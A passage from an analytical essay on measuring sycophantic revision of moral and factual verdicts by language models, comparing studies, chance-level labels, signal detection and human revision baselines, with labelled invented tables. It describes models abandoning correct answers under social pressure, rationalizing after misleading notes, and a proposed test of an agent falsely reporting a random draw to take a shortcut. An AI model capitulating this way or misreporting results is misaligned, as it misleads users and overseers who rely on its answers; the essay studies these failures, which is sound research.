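| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 67.9% | 62.2% | 0.92 |
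| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 11.5% | 12.5% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74.3% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.2% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 36.0% | 39.7% | 1.12 |
| Mean | 69.1% | 1.58 | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models filter social pressure by its direction on factual questions but not on moral ones. However, three models account for much of the average factual ratio of beneficial to harmful rates, which is 1.58. Three others have ratios below 1, and dividing the average beneficial rate by the average harmful rate gives only 1.26. The difference between the two domains just reached significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

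Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer raised the harmful moral rate to 50.7% and the beneficial one to 51.0%, a ratio of 1.01. On factual questions it lowered the ratio to 1.18. With no limit on the length of its reasoning, GPT-4o gave up 56.0% of its correct moral answers when the note cited experts, compared with about 10% when it answered directly. An instruction to ignore outside consensus unless the evidence supported it cut the two moral rates to 16.3% and 17.2%. The prompts therefore changed how much the models complied much more than which notes they complied with.

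Kim and Flanigan also had GPT-4o mini classify 500 of the short reasoning traces, all from cases where a misleading note had overturned a right answer. In 81.6% of the moral traces and 62.8% of the factual ones, the model used the note in its argument. In one trace, it reasoned that people commonly accept staying up late to help a boss, and that this suggests it is morally acceptable. In 16.0% of the moral traces and 34.8% of the factual ones, the reasoning reached the labelled answer but the final choice followed the note.

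They call this rationalization, but the traces are not enough to establish that. A model that sincerely took the experts' opinion as evidence might write the same sentences. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose testing for rationalization by considering what would happen without the reasons or without the wish, and neither can be determined from a single trace. The sample also contains no traces in which the model received a helpful note. If models made the same kind of argument in those cases, the classification would describe how models use notes in general rather than how they go wrong.

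### An anchor at chance level

The bigger problem is the moral accuracy of 50.3%, which is what guessing would give. Let $V$ be a model's first answer and $Y$ the label, and let $F = 1$ if the model abandons its first answer when a note opposes it. Then

$$\text{harmful rate} = P(F=1 \mid V = Y), \qquad \text{beneficial rate} = P(F=1 \mid V \neq Y).$$

Suppose the labels are unrelated both to the first answers and to how easily the model abandons them. Since each label occurs half the time,

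$$P(F=1 \mid V=Y) = \frac{\sum_v P(F=1, V=v)\cdot\frac12}{\sum_v P(V=v)\cdot\frac12} = P(F=1).$$

The same steps give $P(F=1)$ for the beneficial rate, so the ratio is 1 whatever bias the model has.

For example, suppose a model calls 1,600 of 2,000 acts permissible. Under an opposing note, it abandons 10% of those verdicts and 60% of its 400 "impermissible" ones. It makes 240 moves toward "permissible" and 160 away from it, although it started with four times as many verdicts that could move away. If the labels are coin flips, 800 "permissible" and 200 "impermissible" verdicts will match them, and the model will abandon 80 + 120 = 200 of these 1,000. It will also abandon 200 of the 1,000 that don't match. The ratio of the two counts is 1, which does not reflect the model's drift toward "permissible".

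An anchor is therefore useful only if the model can track it, which a researcher has to show first. A ratio of 1.04 together with an accuracy of 50.3% is what we would expect if the labels were unrelated to the models' judgments. Chance accuracy alone does not force the ratio to 1, because a model that always picks the first option might still be easier to move when it is wrong.

The factual results fit this explanation. Across all nine models, the factual ratio rose with accuracy, and the two least accurate models, at 53.0% and 57.8%, had ratios of 1.05 and 0.97. Accuracy alone does not ensure that a model's revisions favor right answers, though, since both Qwen3 models answered more than 70% of the factual questions correctly and still gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

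Other researchers have obtained much higher accuracy on similar moral items. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 clear ETHICS items and collected new human labels for them. Seven models matched those labels 79 to 89% of the time. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), a method that needs no human labels raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the commonsense part of ETHICS from 65% to 86%. GPT-4o scored 94% on the commonsense part of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, but 44.5% on the virtue part, where it earned credit only if it got every item in a group right.

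A model can also score at chance on only some parts of a benchmark. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports accuracies of 71% on commonsense morality and 87% on virtue, but 50% on deontology and justice. The last two scores stayed exactly the same while the researchers adjusted the model's internal activations, as they would if the model gave one fixed answer. Even so, the average over the four parts that Kim and Flanigan used would be about 64%. Their 50.3% is therefore more likely to come from how they converted the items to two options, or matched the options to the labels, than from an inability to recognise ordinary wrongdoing, though their published results don't settle the question.

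In one check, Kim and Flanigan looked only at answers to which a model had given a probability above 0.9, using the seven models that report probabilities. The harmful rate was 41.2% on moral items and 19.3% on factual ones, so low confidence doesn't explain the models' compliance on moral items. But a model can be confident in answers that are unrelated to the labels.

The second check kept only items on which at least seven of the nine models had first given the same answer. The moral ratio was 0.94 and the factual ratio 1.77, so disagreement among models doesn't explain the result either. The models agreed with one another on about two thirds of the moral items, but on those items the first answer matched the label in only 12,390 of 24,282 trials, or 51%, compared with 78% on the factual items. (Each first answer counts twice, once for the notes citing experts and once for those citing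 a majority.)

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, ran into a related problem with labelled pictures of right and wrong conduct. They told thirteen models that their verdict was mistaken and asked again. Accuracy fell on one collection of pictures and often rose on the other, where most models stayed below 50%. Such a rise needn't mean better judgment. With two verdicts, an initial accuracy of $a$ and the same chance $r$ of reversing right and wrong answers, accuracy changes by

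$$(1-a)r - ar = r(1-2a),$$

which is positive whenever $a$ is below one half. One small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered "morally wrong" to at least 99.9% of pictures in both collections after the challenge. It thereby corrected every mistake it had made about wrongful conduct, without judging anything.

### Corrections in arithmetic

Arithmetic provides a baseline where the correct answer is undisputed. In the arithmetic part of SycoLens, Huang and Zhang gave six models a short program that repeatedly updates two counters, and asked whether one counter would end above or below a threshold. The question has two possible answers, as their moral stories do, and the user's lines were the same in both tasks.

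Models tend to return to their usual answer when challenged, and that can look like a correction if the usual answer is right. Huang and Zhang therefore calculate how much more often a challenge overturns wrong answers than right ones, separately for problems that the model usually gets right ($T_+$) and usually gets wrong ($T_-$). They then average the two:

$$\tau = \frac{T_+ + T_-}{2}.$$

A return to the usual answer raises the first number and lowers the second, so it cancels if it is equally strong in both.

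Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected itself in both kinds of problem, with $T_+$ at 60.7 points and $T_-$ at 41.4 when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion. Under most of the civil challenges, 85 to 94% of its replies that showed fresh working ended on the right side. It showed working less often when the user claimed to be certain (43% of replies), but $\tau$ was still 45.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually showed no working, and 98% of its replies without working switched to the user's answer. It abandoned right answers more than wrong ones under the fairly confident opinion, but after "Are you sure?" it abandoned wrong answers more, by 17.5 points. So even for one model and one kind of problem, the balance between correction and capitulation depends on what the user says.

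Written reasoning can make a model less likely to abandon an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with a complete and correct derivation, challenges led the model to abandon it only 4 to 6 points more often than the control did. The difference was 17 to 32 points when they supplied only the value and the verdict. A derivation with one planted error also made the model less likely to abandon its wrong conclusion. Sonnet 4.6 still corrected that conclusion in 57% of replies to "I don't think your answer is right", while it abandoned the correct derivation in 6%. On newly generated problems, written reasoning again made the model less likely to abandon wrong conclusions, but the evidence that it did the same for right ones was inconclusive.

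### Pressure and evidence

A good reviser should respond differently to a challenge that supplies a reason than to one that only disagrees. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, define unsupported yielding as giving up a right answer when the user offers no new information, and rational updating as correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. They tested four open models with three to eight billion parameters on factual, numerical and fact-checking questions.

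| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Ma and colleagues found it hard to train models to resist pressure while still updating on evidence. On the fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced yielding by 32.9 points, but it also reduced updating on the reference note by 53.7 points. Training for both goals together still failed to improve both on 7 of the 16 combinations of model and data set. A low flip rate can therefore mean that a model has stopped updating on evidence.

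The yielding and updating columns don't form a ratio like Kim and Flanigan's, because they involve different messages as well as different questions. Models received bare disagreement after right answers and evidence after wrong ones. A model that accepted every note it read would do extremely well in the updating column. Detecting this would also require showing misleading notes to models that had answered correctly.

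### Comparing the two rates

Flip and recovery rates aren't comparable when a question has many wrong answers, even if the messages are identical. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two very small models on trivia questions without naming an alternative. The models replaced right answers with wrong ones in 41.8% and 43.1% of trials, but wrong answers with right ones in only 12.5% and 14.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that a model changing its answer has many wrong answers to choose from but only one right one.

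Suppose a model drops its answer with probability $r$, whether or not the answer is right, and then chooses at random among the other $k-1$ options. Right answers become wrong at rate $r$, and wrong answers become right at rate $r/(k-1)$. With four options and $r$ = 42%, the recovery rate would be 14%, close to the observed rate, even though the model has no preference for error. Trivia questions have no fixed list of options, so the match is only suggestive. Moral questions with two verdicts avoid this asymmetry, provided the researcher separately counts replies that settle on neither verdict.

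Naming the answer removes most of this difficulty but leaves another. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six invented peers. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, 47.3 points more than when the peers were split. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, 18.8 points more than with the split panel. They note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which limits how much peers can help. The split panel also wasn't neutral. Three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, which already encouraged models to correct wrong answers and discouraged them from abandoning right ones. The raw rates of 62.9% and 51.5% are much closer together than the two increases.

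Ratios have a drawback of their own, in that they depend on how readily a model concedes overall. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, use signal detection theory instead, which separates discrimination from readiness to concede. If $H$ is the share of right challenges a model accepts, $F$ the share of wrong ones, and $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, then

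$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means the model concedes more readily. In Kim and Flanigan's factual results, $d'$ is 0.78 for Mistral Small 24B and 0.71 for GPT-4o, so Mistral discriminated slightly better. GPT-4o still has the higher ratio, 3.26 against Mistral's 2.25, because it rarely conceded.

Basta and colleagues tested seven models on questions that each model answered consistently. They applied the same kinds of pressure to right and wrong answers, used a neutral request to double-check as a control, and counted moves to a third answer separately. Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well between right and wrong answers. Telling models to revise only on checkable grounds mainly changed how readily they conceded, and improved discrimination in just one model.

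They also warn that a high $d'$ does not prove that a model recognises a valid correction. Models usually hold right answers more firmly than wrong ones, so equal pressure will overturn more of the wrong ones even if the model never examines the challenge. That difference in firmness is still useful, but it is a property of the model's first answers. Comparing right and wrong answers that the model holds equally firmly would distinguish the two explanations.

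### Which moral cases have answers

Some moral cases can be judged against a rule. In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, each menu of actions contains at least one that follows a stated norm and one that breaks it, such as entering a false waiting time. *TenetBench* (2026) ties its cases to clauses in professional codes of ethics. This kind of standard is only as good as the rule, and rules have exceptions, but it doesn't depend on a vote.

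Popular consensus covers more cases but is less secure. In Machidon and colleagues' study, pairs of human annotators gave the same verdict only 88% of the time, even on items chosen for clarity. Machidon and colleagues treat the majority verdict as a point of comparison, not as moral truth.

Label errors distort the results disproportionately, because they make up a large share of a good model's apparent mistakes. A model that is right 85% of the time might, when challenged, correct 60% of its errors and abandon 10% of its right answers, a ratio of 6. If one label in ten is wrong at random, nearly two fifths of the model's apparent errors will be right answers with wrong labels, and its measured ratio will fall to about 3.7.

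Crowd labels and expert consensus also measure different things. A crowd label records what most people think, so a note that most respondents chose an option is direct evidence about the label. A model that follows the note isn't necessarily being gullible. Expert consensus is a better test of whether a model resists popular opinion, since it can rest on arguments that most people haven't considered. But experts may share blind spots, and they agree on fewer cases.

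Moral reasoning benchmarks often don't specify a correct verdict. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. Most of the criteria don't depend on reaching a particular conclusion. As a check, other experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The arguments for the two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no significant difference. Such criteria can show whether a revision came with better reasoning, but not which way the verdict should have moved.

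A matching verdict doesn't guarantee matching reasons, either. When Machidon and colleagues asked for the principles behind each judgment that an act was wrong, the principles cited by humans and models overlapped less (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those cited by different humans (0.42). A model can therefore reach the anchored verdict for reasons that its annotators would not accept, and a tally of corrections would still include this as a success.

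### From clear cases to contested ones

The inference from anchored to contested cases assumes that a model revises the same way on both, but there are two reasons to doubt this. A model's verdicts are usually settled on clear cases, and Huang and Zhang's challenges had far larger effects where verdicts were divided. Motivated reasoning should also be easier on contested cases, because a plausible argument for the convenient verdict is usually easy to find.

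Results from arithmetic transfer especially poorly to moral questions. A fairly confident opinion moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 68 to 75 points on the arithmetic problems but by 13.1 on the moral stories. On problems where their own answers were divided, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash instead moved more than 60 points further on moral stories than on arithmetic. The models' answers also did not predict their actions in Basta and colleagues' second experiment, where they played customer-service agents who were allowed to change accounts only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including some that had readily given up correct answers.

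Poor results on clear cases are therefore stronger evidence about contested cases than good results are. A model that capitulates even when nearly everyone agrees on the answer is unlikely to do better where people disagree. Good results would be more reassuring if the anchored items included cases where the model's first verdicts vary but the experts' do not.

### The invented table with expert verdicts

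Suppose a panel of experts agrees on the answers to 80 of the 200 invented dilemmas, and that the agent first judged 40 of these permissible and 40 not. Of the agent's 60 revisions, 24 fall on these 80 dilemmas. Sixteen of the 24 move toward "permissible", and the experts agree with 12 of them. The other 8 move away from it, and the experts agree with 6.

| First verdict on anchored items (invented data) | Wrong, by the experts | Wrong and then revised | Right, by the experts | Right and then revised |
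|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impermissible (40) | 20 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| Permissible (40) | 10 | 6 | 30 | 2 |

Three quarters of the moves in each direction are corrections, so the two shares add up to 150%. If the revisions were unrelated to the experts' verdicts, the shares would add up to about 100%, because whatever raised the chance of agreement in one direction would lower it in the other. The agent also passes the test that Kim and Flanigan's models failed, since its revisions raise the number of correct verdicts from 50 to 62 out of 80.

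The agent corrected 60% of its errors of each kind. It made twice as many corrections toward "permissible" because it had wrongly forbidden twice as many acts as it had wrongly allowed. So the drift on the anchored items mostly reflects the agent's initial errors. The agent also gave up 4 of 20 correct "impermissible" verdicts but only 2 of 30 correct "permissible" ones. This suggests that it favors convenient verdicts, but six capitulations are too few to show that the difference is real.

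The other 36 revisions are on contested dilemmas, where 24 go toward "permissible" and 12 away from it. The split is again two to one, but without known answers it could come from the same over-caution in the first verdicts or from a preference for finishing the task. The researcher could at least check whether the agent's first verdicts were about as firm on the contested dilemmas as on the anchored ones. If they were much less firm, the agent's good record on the anchored dilemmas would be weak evidence about its revisions on the contested ones.

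## The view that people's revisions are the baseline

Contested dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, but a researcher can still find out how people revise their verdicts on them. On this view, people's revisions are the null baseline, and a model is biased only to the extent that its revisions differ from theirs.

One argument for this baseline is that nobody revises like an ideal reasoner. Even Augenblick and Rabin's forecasters moved their beliefs too much, and a standard that every known reasoner fails cannot be used to identify the models worth worrying about. People's revisions also carry information about the cases. If most people who look at a dilemma again become more permissive, they may have noticed a consideration that is easy to miss on a first reading, and the same consideration may explain why a model moves the same way. A test for predictable drift would count that movement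 against the model. People are also the practical comparison, because someone who asks a chatbot whether they wronged a friend might otherwise have asked another person.

The weakness of this view is that people may drift because they share the bias in question. How much this matters depends on how people revise their verdicts.

### How often people change their verdicts unprompted

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with "neither" at 4. They judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognize. After another six to eight days, 241 of them completed a third round.

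| | First to second round | Second to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that changed | 49% | 43% |
| Ratings that crossed the midpoint | 14% | 12% |
| Ratings that left the midpoint | 6% | 4% |
| Ratings that moved onto the midpoint | 5% | 5% |
| Average correlation between rounds | 0.66 | 0.74 |

In the first interval, the reversals covered 3.56 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so they were not just small shifts around the midpoint. More than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, but only about one in twenty reversed three or more. The reversal rate ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas.

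Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used the third round to check whether people had changed their minds for reasons. A change made for a reason should usually last, but people who had reversed a verdict once were more likely to reverse it again, with odds about 4.9 times as high. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness predicted reversals weakly or not at all. The 16% of participants who said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it accounted for only 19% of the reversals in the first interval. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take these results as evidence against reasons being the main cause, though they warn that people often misreport why they changed their minds.

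The odds ratio of 4.9 is weaker evidence against the idea that people revise for reasons than it looks. Suppose each person drew every verdict at random, with a fixed probability for each dilemma. Exactly half of those who reversed once would reverse again the next time. With an overall reversal rate of 14%, only about 8% of the others would reverse, which gives an odds ratio of about 11. If every reversal were instead a lasting change of mind, an earlier reversal would not raise the chance of another. The observed figure lies between these two cases, so some of the changes may have lasted. The comparison is rough because the published figure adjusts for differences between participants and between dilemmas, and because people who remember their last answer may repeat it.

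Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe an earlier experiment by Helzer and colleagues that used five yes-or-no dilemmas and a gap of at least eight days. It also produced a correlation of 0.66, which Helzer and colleagues took as a sign of high consistency. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer across all the dilemmas, which cancels out some of the random changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each of their six dilemmas and averaged the results.

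Neither correlation measures direction. If everyone became one point more permissive, the correlation would still be 1. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's reversal rates also combine moves toward "should" with moves toward "should not", though anyone could separate the two using their public data. They do report one directional result, which is that 45% of the changes that stayed on the same side of the midpoint went toward the end of the scale (95% interval 40% to 50%). These people did not become more extreme the second time, whereas the models that He and colleagues tested usually became more entrenched as they reasoned.

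### What reasons do to people's verdicts

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons, and choose again. Some saw only reasons for their first choice, some saw only reasons against it, and some saw both. People changed their choice more often after reading opposing reasons than supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small, and most people in every group kept their first choice. That choice predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. People also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as motivated evaluation.

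The ratings may have an innocent explanation, because someone who chose an option for certain reasons will naturally rate those reasons highly. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, with 3,001 participants and five political issues, such as fracking and drone strikes. They asked participants how they had made their first decision and whether they had already considered each of the reasons. Participants still favored the reasons that supported their position after the analysis accounted for these answers. In many cases, people who kept their position became more confident after reading eight reasons for each side.

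People changed their verdicts much more often in an experiment by Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. The researchers gave 56 younger and 74 older adults two trolley dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five, and in the footbridge dilemma, pushing a man in front of the trolley does the same. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud, and judged again.

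| Verdicts reversed | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults (19–28) | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Older adults (65–83) | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| All | 32.3% | 36.9% |

The age groups did not differ significantly in how often they reversed their verdicts (p = 0.08). People who had found a dilemma harder were more likely to reverse in both cases, but general trust in AI made no detectable difference. No group judged twice without an argument or heard one from a person, so these rates do not show how much the argument increased reversals or whether its source mattered.

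The published rates combine both directions of reversal, but the first verdicts limit the possibilities. In the footbridge dilemma, 48 of the 130 participants reversed and only 35 had first called the sacrifice appropriate, so at least 13 must have moved toward permitting the push. If people on both sides were equally likely to reverse, about 35 moved toward permission and 13 away from it. In the switch dilemma, where 84 people first approved of the sacrifice, the same assumption implies that about 15 moved toward permission and 27 away from it. A group could therefore shift toward permission in one dilemma and away from it in the other even if its members were equally likely to reverse either verdict.

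Experiments on reflection have also had mixed results. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene had people read about consensual incest between adult siblings, along with a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one, but only when they had extra time to think. In another of the paper's experiments, people who first worked through puzzles with tempting wrong answers gave more utilitarian judgments, meaning they were more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit. But FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an online record of replications of the work, lists two, both of which failed. In one of them, the puzzles did not make judgments more utilitarian.

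A later paper, *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, suggests that reflection can also make people stricter. Across three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 participants, people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral norms than people who relied on intuition, according to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*.

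Most of these reflection experiments compare groups that each judged once, so they show which way reflection shifts verdicts on average, not how individuals revise. Even so, they do not support the idea that people all revise in one direction. The direction seems to depend on the dilemma, the first verdicts and what people think about in between, so a human baseline from one set of cases cannot be assumed to apply to another.

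### A baseline fixed by a coin

Sometimes a researcher knows in advance how often an honest person would reach the convenient result. In *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues asked students to assign one task to themselves and another to a fictitious second participant. One task could earn raffle tickets, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The researchers told the students that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin, and gave them a coin they could flip in private.

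Ten of the 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. So did nine of the ten who did not flip. A fair coin would favour the flipper at least nine times in ten with a probability of

$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1\%.$$

About five of the ten would be expected to lose the toss, so roughly four of those five seem to have taken the better task anyway. The count is not enough to identify those four, because any one of the nine could have won honestly. People who flipped the coin also rated their way of deciding as more moral than those who didn't flip it rated theirs.

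In a follow-up, *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and colleagues labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could decide after the toss what heads had meant. Most flippers still gave themselves the better task. When participants sat in front of a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves, the flippers took the better task half the time, as expected from a fair coin.

Batson's coin-toss experiments are the clearest measure of self-serving judgment because a fair coin sets the baseline at 50%. This baseline requires no theory of belief revision and no comparison group, and it applies to anyone who has agreed to let the coin decide. The results also show why it is dangerous to treat human behaviour as the standard. A model that took the better task in nine tosses out of ten would match Batson's students, so it would count as unbiased by the human baseline.

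A researcher could run a similar test on an AI agent by letting a random draw decide whether it may take a shortcut, then asking it to report the result and act on it. With a log of the draws, she could also identify each false report, which Batson and colleagues could not do. But most moral dilemmas don't involve a random draw, so for those the test cannot replace a comparison with people.

### What people and models must have in common

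A fair comparison gives people and models the same cases, answer scale, delay and challenge. The human studies show how much each of these can matter.

The scale affects what counts as a reversal. On Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's scale, undecided people could choose the midpoint, and about one rating in ten moved onto or off it. Tamura and colleagues' six-point scale had no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side and a single step could reverse a verdict. Yes-or-no questions, which many tests of models use, also force a choice. A study that gives people seven options and a model only two will find different reversal rates even if both hold equally stable opinions.

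Delay is harder to match, because a week doesn't change a model with fixed weights. Rerunning the question in a new conversation, where the model has no record of its first answer, is closest to a long human delay, although a person still remembers something of their answer after a week. Showing the model its first answer and then challenging it is closer to the procedure of Tamura and colleagues, who reminded participants aloud of what they had said.

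The challenge must also have the same wording, and some people should face no challenge, as in a matched control. Subtracting Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% from the 32% and 37% in the trolley experiment would not isolate the effect of the argument, because the two studies differed in participants, dilemmas, scale and delay. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

The footbridge figures show that the researcher should also compare the model with people who gave the same first verdict on the same dilemma. She should give the model and the people the same stake in the outcome, since people judging a stranger's dilemma have nothing to gain from calling an act permissible.

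### Variation between people and variation between runs

People can be evenly divided over a dilemma because each of them is undecided, or because half are firmly on one side and half on the other. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ calls an act permissible on a given occasion, and let $\mu$ be the average of $p_i$ across people. Then

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \text{Var}(p_i) + E[p_i(1-p_i)].$$

The left-hand side is the total variation in single answers. The first term on the right is the variation between people, and the second is the variation within them. If each person drew a new verdict every time they were asked, the share who reversed their verdict when asked again would be twice the second term. In a group that splits evenly, the reversal rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 50%. A rate of 14%, for example, would mean that 28% of the variation is within people and 72% is between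 them.

Running one model many times measures only variation within that model. This affects what one can conclude from *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 using an experiment designed for people. Some choices in the experiment set one sacred value against another. In one, a chief executive can afford to improve either workplace safety or environmental protection, but not both.

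Hubbard and colleagues ran each model 15 times and treated the 60 runs as participants. The models chose the same option (worker safety, or flood prevention in the other version) in 52 runs, the alternative in two, and the midpoint in six. In earlier studies, people facing such choices had split roughly evenly. The models rated these choices about as difficult as choices between two ordinary values, on which they usually stayed neutral or close to it. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models profess difficulty but follow a fixed ranking of values.

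The models' answers were clearly uniform, but the contrast with people is weaker than it looks from the 60 runs. Fifteen runs of one model resemble one person answering 15 times with no memory of the earlier answers, and a person with settled priorities might also choose worker safety every time. The experiment in effect had four respondents, all of whom favoured the same side. Four people choosing by coin toss would all agree one time in eight. In the published example, worker safety was also listed first, and the models may have chosen it partly for that reason.

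A uniform choice is not necessarily a mistake either. Hubbard and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Someone who always picks the same one of two such options does nothing wrong. Uniformity does matter for revisions, though, because if a model always starts from the same verdict, its revisions can be compared only with those of people who also started there.

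A researcher has to ask the same people twice to measure how they revise their moral verdicts. She also has to test many models to generalize about them, because more runs of one model only make the estimate for that model more precise.

### Simulated people

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could simulate matched participants, who are slow to recruit. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, and rated the statement again. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated each person using the same comments and the person's demographic details, personality scores,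 familiarity with the topic and first rating.

When the models were given people's real first ratings, only Llama 3.3 70B showed a detectable average bias in its predicted second ratings. But large errors can cancel out in an average, and the typical error for an individual ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini to 0.90 for Llama. All six models changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost unrelated to people's. When the models also had to guess the first ratings, every model's second ratings differed significantly from people's. Adding demographic and personality details did not consistently improve the predictions.

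The models were predicting other people's views on topics that were not moral dilemmas, so the results do not show how the models would revise their own moral verdicts. However, they show that a simulated crowd is a poor substitute for a human comparison group. A simulation needs first ratings that only real people can provide, and even with those ratings, the models did not reproduce the human pattern of often holding steady and occasionally changing a lot.

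The human ratings are useful in their own right because they shifted in a particular direction. Across participants, the comments on basic income were roughly balanced between the two sides, yet average support fell by 0.43 points among people who rated a statement in favour of it and by 0.36 among those who rated a statement against it. Someone who expected balanced arguments to cancel out would count a similar fall in a model as drift, but it would be normal by the human baseline. To match that baseline, the model's support would have to fall under both wordings, as people's did. Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support by 0.54 points under the favourable statement and hardly at all under the unfavourable one.

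A model that revises its verdicts the way people do is reassuring only to the extent that people had good reasons for their revisions. Following people is good judgment if the comments against basic income persuaded them by being better, but the model is copying a bias if people were just more willing to believe those comments.

### The invented table beside human revisions

Suppose the researcher recruits people to judge the 200 invented dilemmas in the agent's place. She pays each person for finishing the task, and they can continue only after judging the step permissible. For every dilemma, she picks a person whose first verdict matched the agent's, asks them "are you sure?" just as she asked the agent, and records their second verdict on the same two-option scale.

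| Verdicts that changed (invented data) | First verdict "impermissible" (of 100) | First verdict "permissible" (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40 | 20 |
| People | 25 | 15 |

The agent is less steady than the people, reversing 30% of its verdicts while they reversed 20% of theirs, a difference of 10 points with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18. The evidence that the agent leans further toward permission is weaker. The gap between its two reversal rates is 20 points and the people's gap is 10, but if the answers are independent, the difference between these gaps has a standard error of about 8.5 points. Reducing the 95% margin of error on that difference to 10 points would take around 275 dilemmas of each kind.

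Selecting people by their first verdict can also distort the baseline, as it does with a model's runs, because some of them will have given an answer that day that was unusual for them. Control groups who answer twice without the question would show how much of the human gap comes from this selection.

Even if the human figure is precise, people can disagree about whether the 10-point gap in it should count as normal. Treating it as normal excuses half of the agent's drift, but the people were also paid to continue, which may explain part of their gap. Comparing them with a second group, paid the same whatever they decide, would show how much of the gap comes from the payment.

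## What may be shuffled in a permutation test

A permutation test estimates how often drift as large as the observed drift would occur if a baseline held. The researcher picks two labels that would be interchangeable under that baseline, such as "first verdict" and "second verdict", and swaps them at random many times. If the swapped data rarely show as much drift as the real data, the baseline is hard to defend. Each baseline allows a different swap, so two researchers using different baselines can test the same revisions and reach opposite conclusions.

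All such tests assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping the labels does not change the probability of the data. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, show that the set of allowed swaps must also include leaving the data alone, and that undoing a swap or doing two in a row must give a swap in the set. Swapping labels case by case meets these requirements, but using only "balanced" shuffles, in which each new group takes half its members from each old group, does not and can produce far too many false alarms.

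### The procedure

For labels that come in pairs within each case, the steps are:

1. Choose the baseline, and with it the two labels to swap.
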